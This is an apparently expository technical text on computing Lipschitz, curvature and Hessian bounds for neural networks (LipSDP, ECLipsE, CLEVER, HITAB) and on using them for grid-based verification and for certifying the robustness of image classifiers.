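The first layer has norm 10 and the second has norm just over 10, so the product bound is about 100. But the first layer enlarges $x_1$, and the second layer gives that input very little weight. The components of the gradient are $\tanh'(10x_1)$ and $\tanh'(0.1x_2)$. Both reach their maximum of 1 at the origin, so the true constant is $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. The bound is about 70 times too large, so a grid over the two inputs would need about 5,000 times as many points as it would with the true constant.

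The product also ignores the fact that activations never slope downwards. The network

$$f(x) = \tanh(x+1) - \tanh(x-1)$$

has two layers of norm $\sqrt2$, so the product is 2. Its slope is the difference of two numbers between 0 and 1, so it can't exceed 1 in size, and its largest value is about 0.93. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the product holds for every activation with Lipschitz constant 1. One of these is the absolute value, and with the same weights it gives $|x+1| - |x-1|$, which really does have slope 2 between $-1$ and 1.

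Power iteration, the standard method for computing these norms, multiplies a vector by $W$ and its transpose in turn until it lines up with the direction that $W$ stretches most. Luo and colleagues note that the error shrinks at a rate set by the ratio of the two largest singular values (the factors by which $W$ stretches its main directions), so convergence is slow when they are close. The method returns $u^\top W v$ for two unit vectors $u$ and $v$, which can never exceed the true norm. If we stop early, the result is too small and the product of the norms may not be a valid bound. A proof therefore needs to add a margin for this error or use an upper bound on the norm, such as the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $W$.

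### Why exact computation is hard

The gradient of a network with one output and one hidden layer of $n$ ReLU neurons depends only on which neurons are on. To find the longest possible gradient, we may therefore have to consider $2^n$ activation patterns, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ for 100 neurons. We also have to work out which patterns some input can produce.

Luo and colleagues credit Virmaux and Scaman (2018) with proving that computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would also solve a large class of problems widely believed to have none. Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) note in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* that the problem is NP-hard even for shallow ReLU networks. According to Luo and colleagues, a 2020 result by Jordan and Dimakis also rules out fast approximation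 if a standard assumption about the difficulty of logic problems is correct.

These results concern the worst case. A fast method can still give a good bound for a particular network, but it can't guarantee one for every network.

### LipSDP

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced LipSDP, a much tighter bound than the norm product. It uses the limits on an activation's slope, including the lower limit, which the norm product ignores.

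Suppose a neuron's input changes by $d$ and its output changes by $\Delta$. If the slope of the activation always lies between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, then $\Delta$ lies between $\alpha d$ and $\beta d$. We can write this as one quadratic inequality:

$$(\Delta - \alpha d)(\beta d - \Delta) \ge 0.$$

For tanh and ReLU, $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, so the inequality becomes $\Delta(d - \Delta) \ge 0$.

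In the network $\tanh(x+1) - \tanh(x-1)$, a change of $\delta$ in $x$ changes both neurons' inputs by $\delta$. Let $p$ and $q$ be the resulting changes in their outputs, so that the network's output changes by $p - q$. Expanding the brackets confirms that

$$\delta^2 - (p-q)^2 = (\delta - p - q)^2 + 2p(\delta - p) + 2q(\delta - q).$$

The first term on the right is a square, and the other two are nonnegative by the slope inequality. Therefore $|p - q| \le |\delta|$, which proves that 1 is a Lipschitz constant.

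LipSDP automates the search for such an identity. For a network with one hidden layer, it looks for a diagonal matrix $T$ with entries $\lambda_i \ge 0$ such that

$$\begin{pmatrix} -L^2 I & W_1^\top T \\ T W_1 & -2T + W_2^\top W_2 \end{pmatrix} \preceq 0,$$

where $\preceq 0$ means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. To see why this is enough, multiply the matrix on both sides by the vector that lists the input change $\delta$ and the neurons' output changes $\Delta$. With $d = W_1\delta$, the result is

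$$\|W_2\Delta\|^2 - L^2\|\delta\|^2 + 2\sum_i \lambda_i\,\Delta_i(d_i - \Delta_i) \le 0.$$

The sum is nonnegative by the slope inequality, so the output change $W_2\Delta$ is at most $L$ times as long as $\delta$.

For fixed weights, the matrix depends linearly on $L^2$ and the numbers $\lambda_i$. Minimising $L^2$ under this condition is therefore a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex problem for which reliable solvers exist. In the example, the solution is $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$ and $L = 1$. Deeper networks have a larger matrix, with a block for each layer. Solvers work in floating-point arithmetic, so a rigorous proof should also confirm that the returned numbers satisfy the matrix inequality.

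The result is a Lipschitz constant for Euclidean distance. If we measure distance on a grid by the largest change in any coordinate, we have to multiply the constant by $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. For six inputs, this factor is about 2.45.

### The error in the full-matrix version

The 2019 paper also proposed a more accurate version in which $T$ has entries off the diagonal. These entries come from applying the slope inequality to pairs of neurons:

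$$(\Delta_1 - \Delta_2)\big((d_1 - d_2) - (\Delta_1 - \Delta_2)\big) \ge 0.$$

This inequality is false in general. The slope limit compares two values of the same activation function, but $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are changes that start from different points on its curve, so the same change in input can change one neuron's output a lot and another's hardly at all.

Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the error in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* with the function $\tanh(x+1) - \tanh(x-1)$ plus a constant. Both neurons' inputs change by $\delta$, so $d_1 - d_2 = 0$ and the inequality becomes $-(p-q)^2 \ge 0$. This would force $p = q$, so the output could never change. The full-matrix version therefore accepts any positive $L$. The same calculation applies to the narrow spike used earlier to show the limits of testing, which has the same two neurons but with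 much larger input weights. Its slope exceeds nine million, yet the method would certify a constant close to zero.

Pauli and colleagues corrected the theorem by requiring $T$ to be diagonal, and Abdeen and colleagues adopt the same restriction. The mistake also affected a 2022 method for speeding up LipSDP. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024) report in *ECLipsE* that this method is valid only in the one setting that doesn't use such pairs.

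The 2019 experiments may have hidden the problem. Fazlyab and colleagues reported that the full-matrix bounds almost equaled a "naive lower bound", the norm of the product of all the weight matrices. This made the bounds look accurate, but in the two-neuron network the product is zero, so an invalid bound of zero would match the naive lower bound exactly.

### Cost and faster variants

Fazlyab and colleagues describe two versions with a diagonal $T$. LipSDP-Neuron has a separate $\lambda$ for each neuron, and LipSDP-Layer has one for each layer, which makes it faster but less accurate. For a network with one hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds with 500 neurons and 735 seconds with 3,000, which is somewhat less than cubic growth. Abdeen and colleagues give a cubic complexity for the closely related program they solve during training.

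For deep networks, Fazlyab and colleagues split the network into groups of layers, bounded each group's Lipschitz constant and multiplied the bounds. With groups of five layers, LipSDP-Neuron computed a bound for a network of 500 layers with 100 neurons each in about 12 minutes. But multiplying the groups' bounds has the same weakness as the norm product at each boundary between groups.

ECLipsE avoids the split by working through the matrix inequality one layer at a time. It solves a small SDP for each layer and passes a matrix to the next, so the bound still accounts for directions that earlier layers shrink. ECLipsE-Fast uses one $\lambda$ per layer and calculates it from a formula, without a solver. According to Xu and Sivaranjani, the amount of computation for $n$ hidden layers of $m$ neurons is proportional to $n^4m^4$ for LipSDP, $nm^4$ for ECLipsE and $nm^3$ for ECLipsE-Fast.

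In tests on random networks with 80 neurons per layer, LipSDP-Neuron failed to finish within 15 minutes at 30 layers, and LipSDP-Layer failed to do so at 50 layers. ECLipsE and ECLipsE-Fast handled networks of up to 100 layers, and their bounds were close to those of the corresponding LipSDP version where that version finished. ECLipsE-Fast took 15.6 seconds for 50 layers of 1,000 neurons, while ECLipsE exceeded a 30-minute limit once the width reached 300.

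Syed and Hu found that the formula in ECLipsE-Fast isn't always the best choice. They multiply its $\lambda$ by an adjustable number $c$ between 0 and 2, and they also derive other formulas. One of these, ECLipsE-GC, gives each neuron its own $\lambda$ by adding up the absolute values in a row of a matrix. Every formula gives a valid upper bound, so we can compute them all and keep the smallest. The two small networks from the start of this section show how much the choice can matter:

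| Method | $0.1\tanh(10x_1) + 10\tanh(0.1x_2)$ | $\tanh(x+1) - \tanh(x-1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Norm product | 100 | 2 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 70.7 | 1.41 |
| ECLipsE-Fast with the best $c$ | 50.5 | just above 1 |
| ECLipsE-GC with the best $c$ | 1.41 | just above 1 |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 1.41 | 1 |
| True constant | 1.41 | 0.93 |

The first network needs very different values of $\lambda$ for its two neurons, so methods with one value per layer do badly. For ECLipsE-GC, the best $c$ is 1 for the first network and close to 2 for the second.

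The gains on larger networks were modest. For three-layer networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, the best of Syed and Hu's bounds was 3% to 8% lower than ECLipsE-Fast's, for example 17.32 instead of 18.79. For a random network with 100 layers of 100 neurons, it was 9% lower. A value of $c$ that tightened the bounds for the digit networks loosened them for the random ones, so a user has to search for a good value each time.

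### Local constants

These bounds are global, but a verifier that checks small boxes one at a time needs only a local constant for each box. The local constant can be much smaller if some tanh neurons are saturated throughout the box, meaning their inputs are far enough from zero that their outputs are almost constant.

Consider a chain of two neurons,

$$y = 2\tanh(3\tanh(5x)).$$

The slope at $x = 0$ is $2 \times 3 \times 5 = 30$, so the global constant is exactly 30. For $x$ between 0.5 and 0.6, we can find a local constant in three steps:

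1. The first neuron's input lies between 2.5 and 3, so its slope is at most $\tanh'(2.5) \approx 0.0266$.
2. Its output lies between 0.986 and 0.996, so the second neuron's input is at least 2.958 and its slope is at most 0.0108.
3. The slope of the whole chain is therefore at most $30 \times 0.0266 \times 0.0108 \approx 0.0086$.

The local constant is more than 3,000 times smaller than the global constant. If the margin at each checked point is 0.1, covering this interval takes 15 points with the global constant of 30 and one point with the local constant. If six inputs each needed 15 points, the grid would have more than 11 million points.

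A local constant is valid only inside its box. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to about 1.99 at $x = 0.5$, a change that the local constant would wrongly rule out. Saturation also lowers the constant only where it occurs, so an interval that includes $x = 0$ still has a constant of 30, however short it is.

*Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab, 2020) uses the same idea to make LipSDP local. It first bounds each neuron's input over the box. For the first layer this bound is exact, because the input to a neuron with weights $w_j$ varies by at most $\sum_j |w_j| r_j$ on either side of its value at the center of the box, where $r_j$ is the half-width of the box in coordinate $j$. For later layers, it bounds the inputs by enclosing each activation between two straight lines. The smallest and largest slopes of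 the activation on the resulting interval then replace 0 and 1 in the slope inequality.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) combines local slopes with the layer-by-layer method. It bounds the Lipschitz constant of each neuron's input as a function of the network's input, then uses that bound to limit how far the neuron's input can move within a ball. This range gives the slope limits for the next step. The amount of computation still grows in proportion to the number of layers. In the paper's experiments, the network's Lipschitz bound approached the norm of the Jacobian at the ball's centre as the ball shrank. This is expected, because when each neuron's two slope limits are equal, the slope inequality allows only one $\Delta$ and the network behaves like a linear map.

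We can also bound the Jacobian directly. By the chain rule, it is

$$J(x) = W_\ell\,D_{\ell-1}(x)\,W_{\ell-1} \cdots D_1(x)\,W_1,$$

where each $D_k(x)$ is a diagonal matrix of the activations' slopes. If we know an interval for each slope, we can multiply these matrices with intervals in place of numbers and obtain an interval for every entry of $J$. Take $\tanh(x+1) - \tanh(x-1)$ for $x$ between 2 and 3. The first neuron's slope lies between 0.001 and 0.010, and the second's between 0.070 and 0.420. The derivative therefore lies between $-0.419$ and $-0.060$, which gives a local constant of 0.419. The true value is about 0.410.

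The interval also proves that the function decreases throughout this range. A Lipschitz constant cannot show this because it doesn't include the sign of the derivative, which matters for Lyapunov and barrier conditions. Interval multiplication treats the slopes as independent, although they all depend on the same input, so it can overestimate the derivative's range. This overestimate tends to grow from layer to layer, and splitting the input box reduces it.

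The Fast-Lip method applies the same principle to ReLU networks. Luo and colleagues explain that it sorts neurons by whether they are always on in the region, always off, or uncertain. A neuron that is always on contributes a fixed amount to the gradient, and an uncertain one contributes either that amount or nothing. Mixed-integer programming can compute exact local constants, but *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes that this works only for small networks.

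### Estimates that can be too small

Another approach is to compute the gradient at many random points and take the largest norm. This is much easier than finding an upper bound, and it works with any differentiable network. But the result is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, so it can't support a proof. The same is true of the steepest slope between sampled states of an unknown system.

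A 2018 method called CLEVER is meant to correct for this. It scores how robust a classifier is near a given input without relying on any particular attack. According to Luo and colleagues, CLEVER samples gradients in a ball around the input and records the length of the longest. According to a theorem in statistics, the largest value in a big random sample approximately follows one of three types of distribution under suitable conditions. CLEVER fits one of these, the reverse Weibull, which has a finite upper limit, and uses that limit as its estimate of the local Lipschitz constant.

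CLEVER's fitted value can exceed the largest sampled gradient and still be below the true constant. Fazlyab and colleagues and *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* both point out that CLEVER gives no guarantee. For a classifier, the gap between the winning score and each rival score is divided by the Lipschitz constant of their difference. The smallest result is the safe distance. If the estimated constants are half the true ones, the claimed distance is twice what the true constants justify.

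Very steep networks aren't the only ones that cause trouble. Take a single neuron with ten inputs,

$$g(x) = \tanh\big(10(x_1 + \dots + x_{10} - 9)\big),$$

on the box $[-1,1]^{10}$. Each input weight is 10, and the true constant is $10\sqrt{10} \approx 31.6$. The slope is large only where the inputs add up to about 9, near one corner of the box. A random point has a sum above 8 with probability $1/10!$, or about one in 3.6 million. With 100,000 random points, there is a 97% chance that none of them does. Every sampled gradient is then shorter than $3 \times 10^{-7}$, and a fitted distribution has only these tiny values to work with.

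A verifier that used such an estimate would wrongly conclude that $g \le 0$. Every sampled value of $g$ is almost exactly $-1$, so a single check would appear to cover the whole box, but $g$ is positive wherever the sum exceeds 9 and reaches almost 1 at the corner. Nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake. Here the norm product gives the exact Lipschitz constant in one line.

The distinction between a bound and an estimate isn't always clear in the literature. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* lists the SeqLip method among the certified bounds, while Xu and Sivaranjani leave it out of their comparison because it isn't a true upper bound. Fazlyab and colleagues explain that SeqLip uses a greedy search to maximize a function over a very large set of possible slopes. The search can stop below the maximum, so its result can be too small.

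Sampling is still useful for judging how loose a valid bound is. For $\tanh(x+1) - \tanh(x-1)$, fine sampling gives a slope of 0.93 and LipSDP proves a bound of 1. The true constant lies between them, so no method could lower the bound by more than about 7%.

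## How is curvature bounded, and how much does it tighten the guarantee?

Where a network is almost flat, a curvature bound lets a single check cover a larger radius than a Lipschitz constant does. Both are computed from the network's weights. In a six-dimensional grid proof, the curvature bound can cut the number of checks by a factor of tens of thousands.

### One hidden layer

Take a network with one output and one hidden layer,

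$$f(x) = \sum_j v_j\,\sigma(z_j), \qquad z_j = w_j \cdot x + b_j.$$

Differentiating twice gives

$$\nabla f(x) = \sum_j v_j\,\sigma'(z_j)\,w_j, \qquad \nabla^2 f(x) = \sum_j v_j\,\sigma''(z_j)\,w_j w_j^\top.$$

In the Hessian, only the numbers $\sigma''(z_j)$ depend on $x$. The curvature in the direction of a unit vector $u$ is the sum of $v_j\,\sigma''(z_j)\,(w_j \cdot u)^2$ over all neurons. The squares are never negative, so replacing each $v_j\,\sigma''(z_j)$ with its largest possible value $p_j$ can't lower the sum. The curvature is therefore at most the largest eigenvalue of

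$$P = \sum_j p_j\,w_j w_j^\top,$$

whatever the input and direction. The smallest possible values of $v_j\,\sigma''(z_j)$ give a lower bound in the same way. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* introduced both bounds in 2020.

For tanh, $\sigma''$ lies between $-0.770$ and $0.770$. The network $0.1\tanh(10x_1) + 10\tanh(0.1x_2)$ from the previous section therefore has

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 7.70 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.077 \end{pmatrix},$$

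and 7.70 is exactly its largest curvature. For $\tanh(x+1) - \tanh(x-1)$, the bound is $2 \times 0.770 = 1.54$, while the true maximum is 1.28. The bound is too large because the two neurons don't bend most sharply at the same $x$.

The signs of the output weights affect the curvature bound when $\sigma''$ has a fixed sign. The second derivative of softplus lies between 0 and 0.25, so a neuron with output weight 2 adds between 0 and 0.5 to the curvature, and one with output weight $-2$ adds between $-0.5$ and 0. This is why the earlier example with two softplus neurons had a curvature of at most 0.5 rather than 1.

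The bound also becomes much smaller if it only has to hold in a small box. A tanh neuron whose input stays between 2.5 and 3 has $\sigma''$ between $-0.053$ and $-0.019$. Its second derivative is about 15 times smaller in magnitude than the global limit, and we know it is negative.

### Deeper networks

In a deep network, each hidden layer adds its own contribution to the Hessian. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* gives the formula

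$$\nabla^2 f = \sum_{\ell} B_\ell^\top\,\mathrm{diag}\big(F_\ell \odot \sigma''(z^\ell)\big)\,B_\ell,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors component by component. $B_\ell$ is the Jacobian of layer $\ell$'s inputs $z^\ell$ with respect to $x$, and $F_\ell$ is the gradient of the network's output with respect to that layer's outputs. A neuron therefore contributes a lot if $x$ affects it strongly, its activation is curved at that point, and the output depends strongly on it.

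For the chain $y = 2\tanh(3\tanh(5x))$, with $z_1 = 5x$ and $z_2 = 3\tanh(5x)$, the formula becomes

$$y'' = 150\,\sigma'(z_2)\,\sigma''(z_1) + 450\,\sigma'(z_1)^2\,\sigma''(z_2).$$

Since $\sigma'$ is at most 1 and $|\sigma''|$ is at most 0.770, the curvature is at most $600 \times 0.770 = 462$. The true maximum is about 358.

For wider networks, the 2020 method bounds $B_\ell$ by multiplying the norms of the weight matrices. The formula squares $B_\ell$, so if this product overestimates the Lipschitz constant of the early layers by a factor of 10, it overestimates the curvature contribution by a factor of 100. These overestimates tend to grow with depth.

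Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, build the bound one layer at a time instead. Suppose $h(x) = f(g(x))$, so that $Dh(x) = Df(g(x))\,Dg(x)$, where $D$ denotes the Jacobian. Moving from $x$ to $y$ changes both factors, and we can treat the two changes separately:

$$Dh(x) - Dh(y) = Df(g(x))\big(Dg(x) - Dg(y)\big) + \big(Df(g(x)) - Df(g(y))\big)Dg(y).$$

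Taking norms gives, for Euclidean distance,

$$L_{Dh} \le L_f\,L_{Dg} + L_{Df}\,L_g^2.$$

In the chain, $g(x) = \tanh(5x)$ has $L_g = 5$ and $L_{Dg} = 19.2$, while $f(u) = 2\tanh(3u)$ has $L_f = 6$ and $L_{Df} = 13.9$. The rule gives 462 again. Its advantage is that we can insert any valid Lipschitz constants, including ones much tighter than the norm product. It also works for networks with several outputs, convolutional layers and skip connections.

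The rule needs only a Jacobian with a Lipschitz constant, not a Hessian, so it also covers ELU networks with $\alpha = 1$.

### Tighter constants for the layers

The rule still needs a curvature bound for each layer. A simple bound multiplies 0.770 by the norm of the output weights, the norm of the input weights and the length of the longest row of input weights. For the earlier network $0.1\tanh(10x_1) + 10\tanh(0.1x_2)$, treated as a single layer with its output weights, this gives $0.770 \times 10 \times 10 \times 10 = 770$, which is 100 times too large.

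Entesari and colleagues improve this bound by listing all the entries of the Jacobian in one vector. That vector has the form $A\sigma'(Wx + b)$ plus a constant, so it is a network layer with activation $\sigma'$, and $0.770\,\|A\|\,\|W\|$ is a Lipschitz constant for it. Each column of $A$ combines the input and output weights of one neuron. Here the columns have lengths $10 \times 0.1 = 1$ and $0.1 \times 10 = 1$, so $\|A\| = 1$ and the bound is 7.70, which is the exact value.

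Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, tighten the Lipschitz constants with loop transformation. This is the same idea that Badings and colleagues used: it splits each activation into a linear part (for tanh, $\tfrac12 z$) and a remainder. For a tanh network with one hidden layer, it gives

$$L \le \tfrac12\|W_2W_1\| + \tfrac12\|W_2\|\,\|W_1\|.$$

The first term accounts for cancellation between the layers. For $\tanh(x+1) - \tanh(x-1)$, $W_2W_1$ is zero, so the bound is 1, which equals the LipSDP bound and is half the norm product. In deeper networks, the split applies at every layer.

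In a small box, each neuron has its own slope limits $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Sharifi and Fazlyab prove that using $\beta/2$ as the linear slope never gives a worse bound than the norm product, which uses no split. The midpoint $(\alpha+\beta)/2$ can give a worse one. For their example network with two neurons, the bound is 6.2 with the norm product, 6.6 with the midpoint and 6.1 with $\beta/2$.

They also give each neuron its own limit on $\sigma''$ in the box. On the interval from 0.5 to 0.6, both neurons in the chain are saturated, and the formula for $y''$ gives a curvature of at most 0.092, about 5,000 times smaller than the global bound. The 2020 paper also tried local bounds, but for deep networks it used a single limit on $\sigma'$ and $\sigma''$ for all neurons. One neuron with an input near zero can keep such a limit high, and the paper reports no significant improvement.

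A curvature proof around a checked point always compares the gradient there with the gradient elsewhere, so it can also use a smaller constant that needs to hold only for pairs of points that include the checked one. Entesari and colleagues call this an anchored Lipschitz constant. For tanh at $x = 2$ it is below 0.582, while the global constant is 1.

### How fast the Hessian can change

A curvature bound still assumes the worst curvature everywhere. To use the Hessian at the checked point instead, we need a Hessian Lipschitz constant. In a 2026 paper, Entesari and Fazlyab give what they believe is the first practical method for bounding this constant in a deep network. The method is part of their verifier, HITAB.

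For functions of a single number, the calculation follows from differentiating the chain rule twice more:

$$(f \circ g)''' = f'''(g)\,(g')^3 + 3f''(g)\,g'\,g'' + f'(g)\,g'''.$$

The bound for a network has the same structure and is built layer by layer, combining the constants for the layers so far with those of the next layer. The term with $(g')^3$ uses the cube of the earlier layers' Lipschitz constant, so overestimating that constant by a factor of 2 makes the term 8 times larger.

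In the chain, the largest values of $|f'''|$ and $|g'''|$ are 108 and 250, and the three terms give $13{,}500 + 4{,}000 + 1{,}500 = 19{,}000$. The complete set of constants is:

| Constant of $2\tanh(3\tanh(5x))$ | Bound | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant | 30 | 30 |
| Curvature | 462 | about 358 |
| Hessian Lipschitz constant | 19,000 | 15,000 |

The bounds are fairly tight here, but the constants grow rapidly with each derivative. In a wide layer, the bound also sums the absolute contributions of all the neurons, so contributions of opposite sign can't cancel. Entesari and Fazlyab reduce this problem by combining the last hidden layer and the output layer into one step, much like the matrix $A$ above.

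### Three upper bounds around a checked point

Suppose we check a network at $x_c$ and want an upper bound on $f$ within Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$. Depending on how many derivatives we compute at $x_c$, we can use

$$U_0 = f + L_f\,\varepsilon,$$

$$U_1 = f + \|\nabla f\|\,\varepsilon + \tfrac12 L_{\nabla f}\,\varepsilon^2,$$

$$U_2 = f + \|\nabla f\|\,\varepsilon + \tfrac12(\lambda_{\max})_+\,\varepsilon^2 + \tfrac16 L_{\nabla^2 f}\,\varepsilon^3.$$

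Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and $f$, $\nabla f$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are evaluated at $x_c$. $L_{\nabla f}$ is a curvature bound, $L_{\nabla^2 f}$ is a Lipschitz constant of the Hessian, and $(\lambda_{\max})_+ = \max(\lambda_{\max}, 0)$.

To derive $U_1$, we follow a straight line from $x_c$ to $x_c + \delta$. A fraction $t$ of the way along, the gradient has changed by at most $L_{\nabla f}\,t\,\|\delta\|$. This adds at most $L_{\nabla f}\,t\,\|\delta\|^2$ to the rate at which $f$ increases with $t$, and integrating over $t$ from 0 to 1 gives the factor $\tfrac12$. For $U_2$, we bound the change in the Hessian in the same way and integrate twice, which gives $\tfrac16$.

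Comparing the formulas shows when the extra derivative helps. $U_1$ is at least as good as $U_0$ when

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{2(L_f - \|\nabla f\|)}{L_{\nabla f}},$$

and $U_2$ is at least as good as $U_1$ when

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{3\big(L_{\nabla f} - (\lambda_{\max})_+\big)}{L_{\nabla^2 f}}.$$

A single tanh neuron shows that each of the three bounds can be the best. Its constants are 1, 0.770 and 2. The table gives the largest increase that each bound allows within a distance of 0.5:

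| Checked point | Slope | Second derivative | $U_0$ | $U_1$ | $U_2$ | True increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.596 | 0.542 | 0.462 |
| 1 | 0.42 | −0.64 | 0.500 | 0.306 | 0.252 | 0.144 |
| −1 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.500 | 0.306 | 0.332 | 0.300 |

At 0, the slope already equals the Lipschitz constant, so $U_0$ is best. At 1, the curve bends downwards, which favours $U_2$. At $-1$, the second derivative is close to its maximum, so replacing the curvature bound with the actual value reduces the bound by less than the cubic term adds. HITAB computes all three bounds and keeps the smallest, since the quantities in $U_2$ also give the other two with almost no extra computation.

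In steeper networks, the higher-order bounds help only at short distances. At a point of the chain where the slope is close to zero, $U_1$ is tighter than $U_0$ up to a distance of about 0.13. $U_2$ is never tighter than $U_1$ beyond about 0.07, even where the second derivative is zero or negative.

$U_2$ is also loose because it maximises each term separately, although the terms can reach their maxima in different directions. Suppose the gradient is $(1, 0)$ and the Hessian is diagonal with entries $-1$ and $1$. Within a distance of 0.5, the linear and quadratic terms together are at most 0.375. Maximising them separately gives $0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625$, because the function is steepest along the first axis but curves upwards along the second. Entesari and Fazlyab found that maximising the terms together numerically improved the bounds only modestly for the extra computation.

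We can sometimes tighten the bound more by moving the point where we compute the derivatives. Sharifi and Fazlyab prove that moving it a limited distance towards the worst corner of a box never makes $U_1$ worse. For tanh on the interval from 0.5 to 1.5, $U_1$ at the centre gives an upper bound of 1.068. Computing the value and slope at 1.27 instead lowers the bound to 0.936. The true maximum is 0.905.

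### The six-dimensional grid again

In the earlier grid example, the Lipschitz constant was 5 and the margin 0.1, so each check covered a radius of 0.02. Suppose that the curvature bound is also 5, measured in the same norm. If the slope at a checked point is $G$, the margin is $m$ and the curvature bound is $K$, solving $U_1 = 0$ gives the radius

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\sqrt{G^2 + 2Km} - G}{K}.$$

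At a maximum inside the region, the gradient is zero. A margin of 0.1 then allows a radius of $\sqrt{2 \times 0.1/5} = 0.2$, ten times larger than before. The gain shrinks as the slope increases:

| Slope at the checked point | Radius from $U_1$ | Radius from $U_0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.020 |
| 2.5 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| 4.9 | 0.0202 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.0198 | 0.020 |

When the slope is close to the Lipschitz constant, $U_0$ is already almost exact because $g$ does rise that fast. With a slope of 5 and a curvature of at most 5, $g$ must reach zero within a distance of about 0.0202 in the steepest direction, so no valid method can certify a much larger radius there.

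This doesn't ruin the grid, because a function that stays below $-0.1$ throughout the box can't be both steep and close to $-0.1$ at the centre of a large cell. Suppose a cell has half-width $r$. Moving from its centre to the corner where the linear estimate is highest raises $g$ by at least $Gr - \tfrac12Kr^2$, and $g$ is still at most $-m$ at that corner. Therefore

$$g + Gr + \tfrac12 K r^2 \le -m + Kr^2.$$

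The left-hand side is $U_1$, so every check succeeds if $r \le \sqrt{m/K}$, which is 0.141 in this example. Eight points per axis are then enough, which in six dimensions means about 262,000 points instead of 16 billion. Passing every check proves the property, so there is no need to know in advance that $g$ stays below $-0.1$.

Each check now needs a gradient as well as a value, but the coarser grid saves far more computation than the gradients add. This advantage grows as the margin shrinks. With a margin of 0.001, $U_0$ needs 5,000 points per axis and $U_1$ needs 71.

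Most curvature bounds use the Euclidean norm, but grid cells are boxes. The corner of a six-dimensional cube with half-width $r$ is at a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt6\,r$ from the centre, so the quadratic term in $U_1$ is six times larger for the same $r$. If both constants of 5 are for the Euclidean norm, the grid needs 18 points per axis with $U_1$ (34 million in total) and 123 per axis with $U_0$ ($3.5 \times 10^{12}$ in total).

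Using the Hessian can extend the radius at a maximum further. The gradient is zero there and the Hessian has no positive eigenvalue, so the linear and quadratic terms of $U_2$ vanish. With a Hessian Lipschitz constant of 20, a margin of 0.1 allows a radius of about 0.31.

### Certificates for image classifiers

Researchers first used these curvature bounds to protect image classifiers against small changes to an image. For each wrong class, $g$ is its score minus the score of the correct class. The radius formula above, which Entesari and colleagues derived in 2024, then gives a distance within which that class can't overtake the correct one. The smallest of these distances over all wrong classes is the certified radius.

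The 2020 paper computes a radius by optimisation instead. To find the distance from an image $x_0$ to the nearest point where $g = 0$, it minimises

$$\tfrac12\|x - x_0\|^2 + \eta\,g(x)$$

for a chosen number $\eta$. On the boundary the second term vanishes, so the minimum is never more than half the squared distance to the nearest boundary point. Finding the minimum is normally hard because $g$ has many bends. But the first term has curvature 1 in every direction, so if $|\eta|$ is at most $1/K$ the sum is convex, and simple descent finds its global minimum. The method then searches for the best $\eta$. If the final $x$ lies exactly on the boundary, it is provably the closest point where the two scores are equal.

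In tests on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the method found the provably closest point for 44.17% of images with a two-layer network, 22.59% with three layers and 19.53% with four. These networks had been trained with a penalty on the curvature bound. Without the penalty, the rates were 2.24%, 0.12% and 0.01%.

The penalty matters because the bound worsens quickly with depth. In normally trained sigmoid networks, the average certified radius fell from 0.485 with two layers to 0.069 with three and 0.0045 with four. CROWN, a competing method that encloses activations between straight lines, gave 0.195 for the four-layer network. With a small curvature penalty, the curvature method certified an average radius of 1.05 for four layers, compared with 0.41 for CROWN, and test accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

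At a radius of 1.58, *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* compared its training method with two others that also produce certified networks:

| Layers | Certified accuracy with curvature training | Best competing result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.79% | 44.96% |
| 3 | 57.78% | 44.74% |
| 4 | 53.19% | 44.66% |

The networks with curvature training also classified more unmodified images correctly. However, unless stated otherwise, the experiments compute the radius only for the runner-up class. A change that doesn't move the image into that class could still move it into another wrong class, so a complete certificate would have to cover all of them.

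Entesari and colleagues also tested their curvature penalty on CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs, against an earlier method that uses Lipschitz constants to enlarge the certified radius during training. In a six-layer fully connected network, certified accuracy rose from 42.73% to 52.09% at a radius of 36/255, and from 12.6% to 29.17% at 108/255. Ordinary accuracy also rose, from 60.63% to 62.1%. In another network, whose layers all had Lipschitz constant 1, the penalty increased certified accuracy at 108/255 from 26.5% to 31.6% but reduced ordinary accuracy from 57.2% to 53.2%.

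A curvature bound can also prove that an attack exists. If the score gap is small and its slope is large, the slope can't flatten before the gap reaches zero and the classifier changes its answer, just as $g$ had to reach zero near the steep grid point. For one network with an ordinary accuracy of 56.19%, the bound proved that 645 of the 10,000 test images could be misclassified with a change of at most 36/255. At most 49.74% of the images can therefore be both correctly classified and robust at that radius, and the certificates prove that at least 47.16% are.

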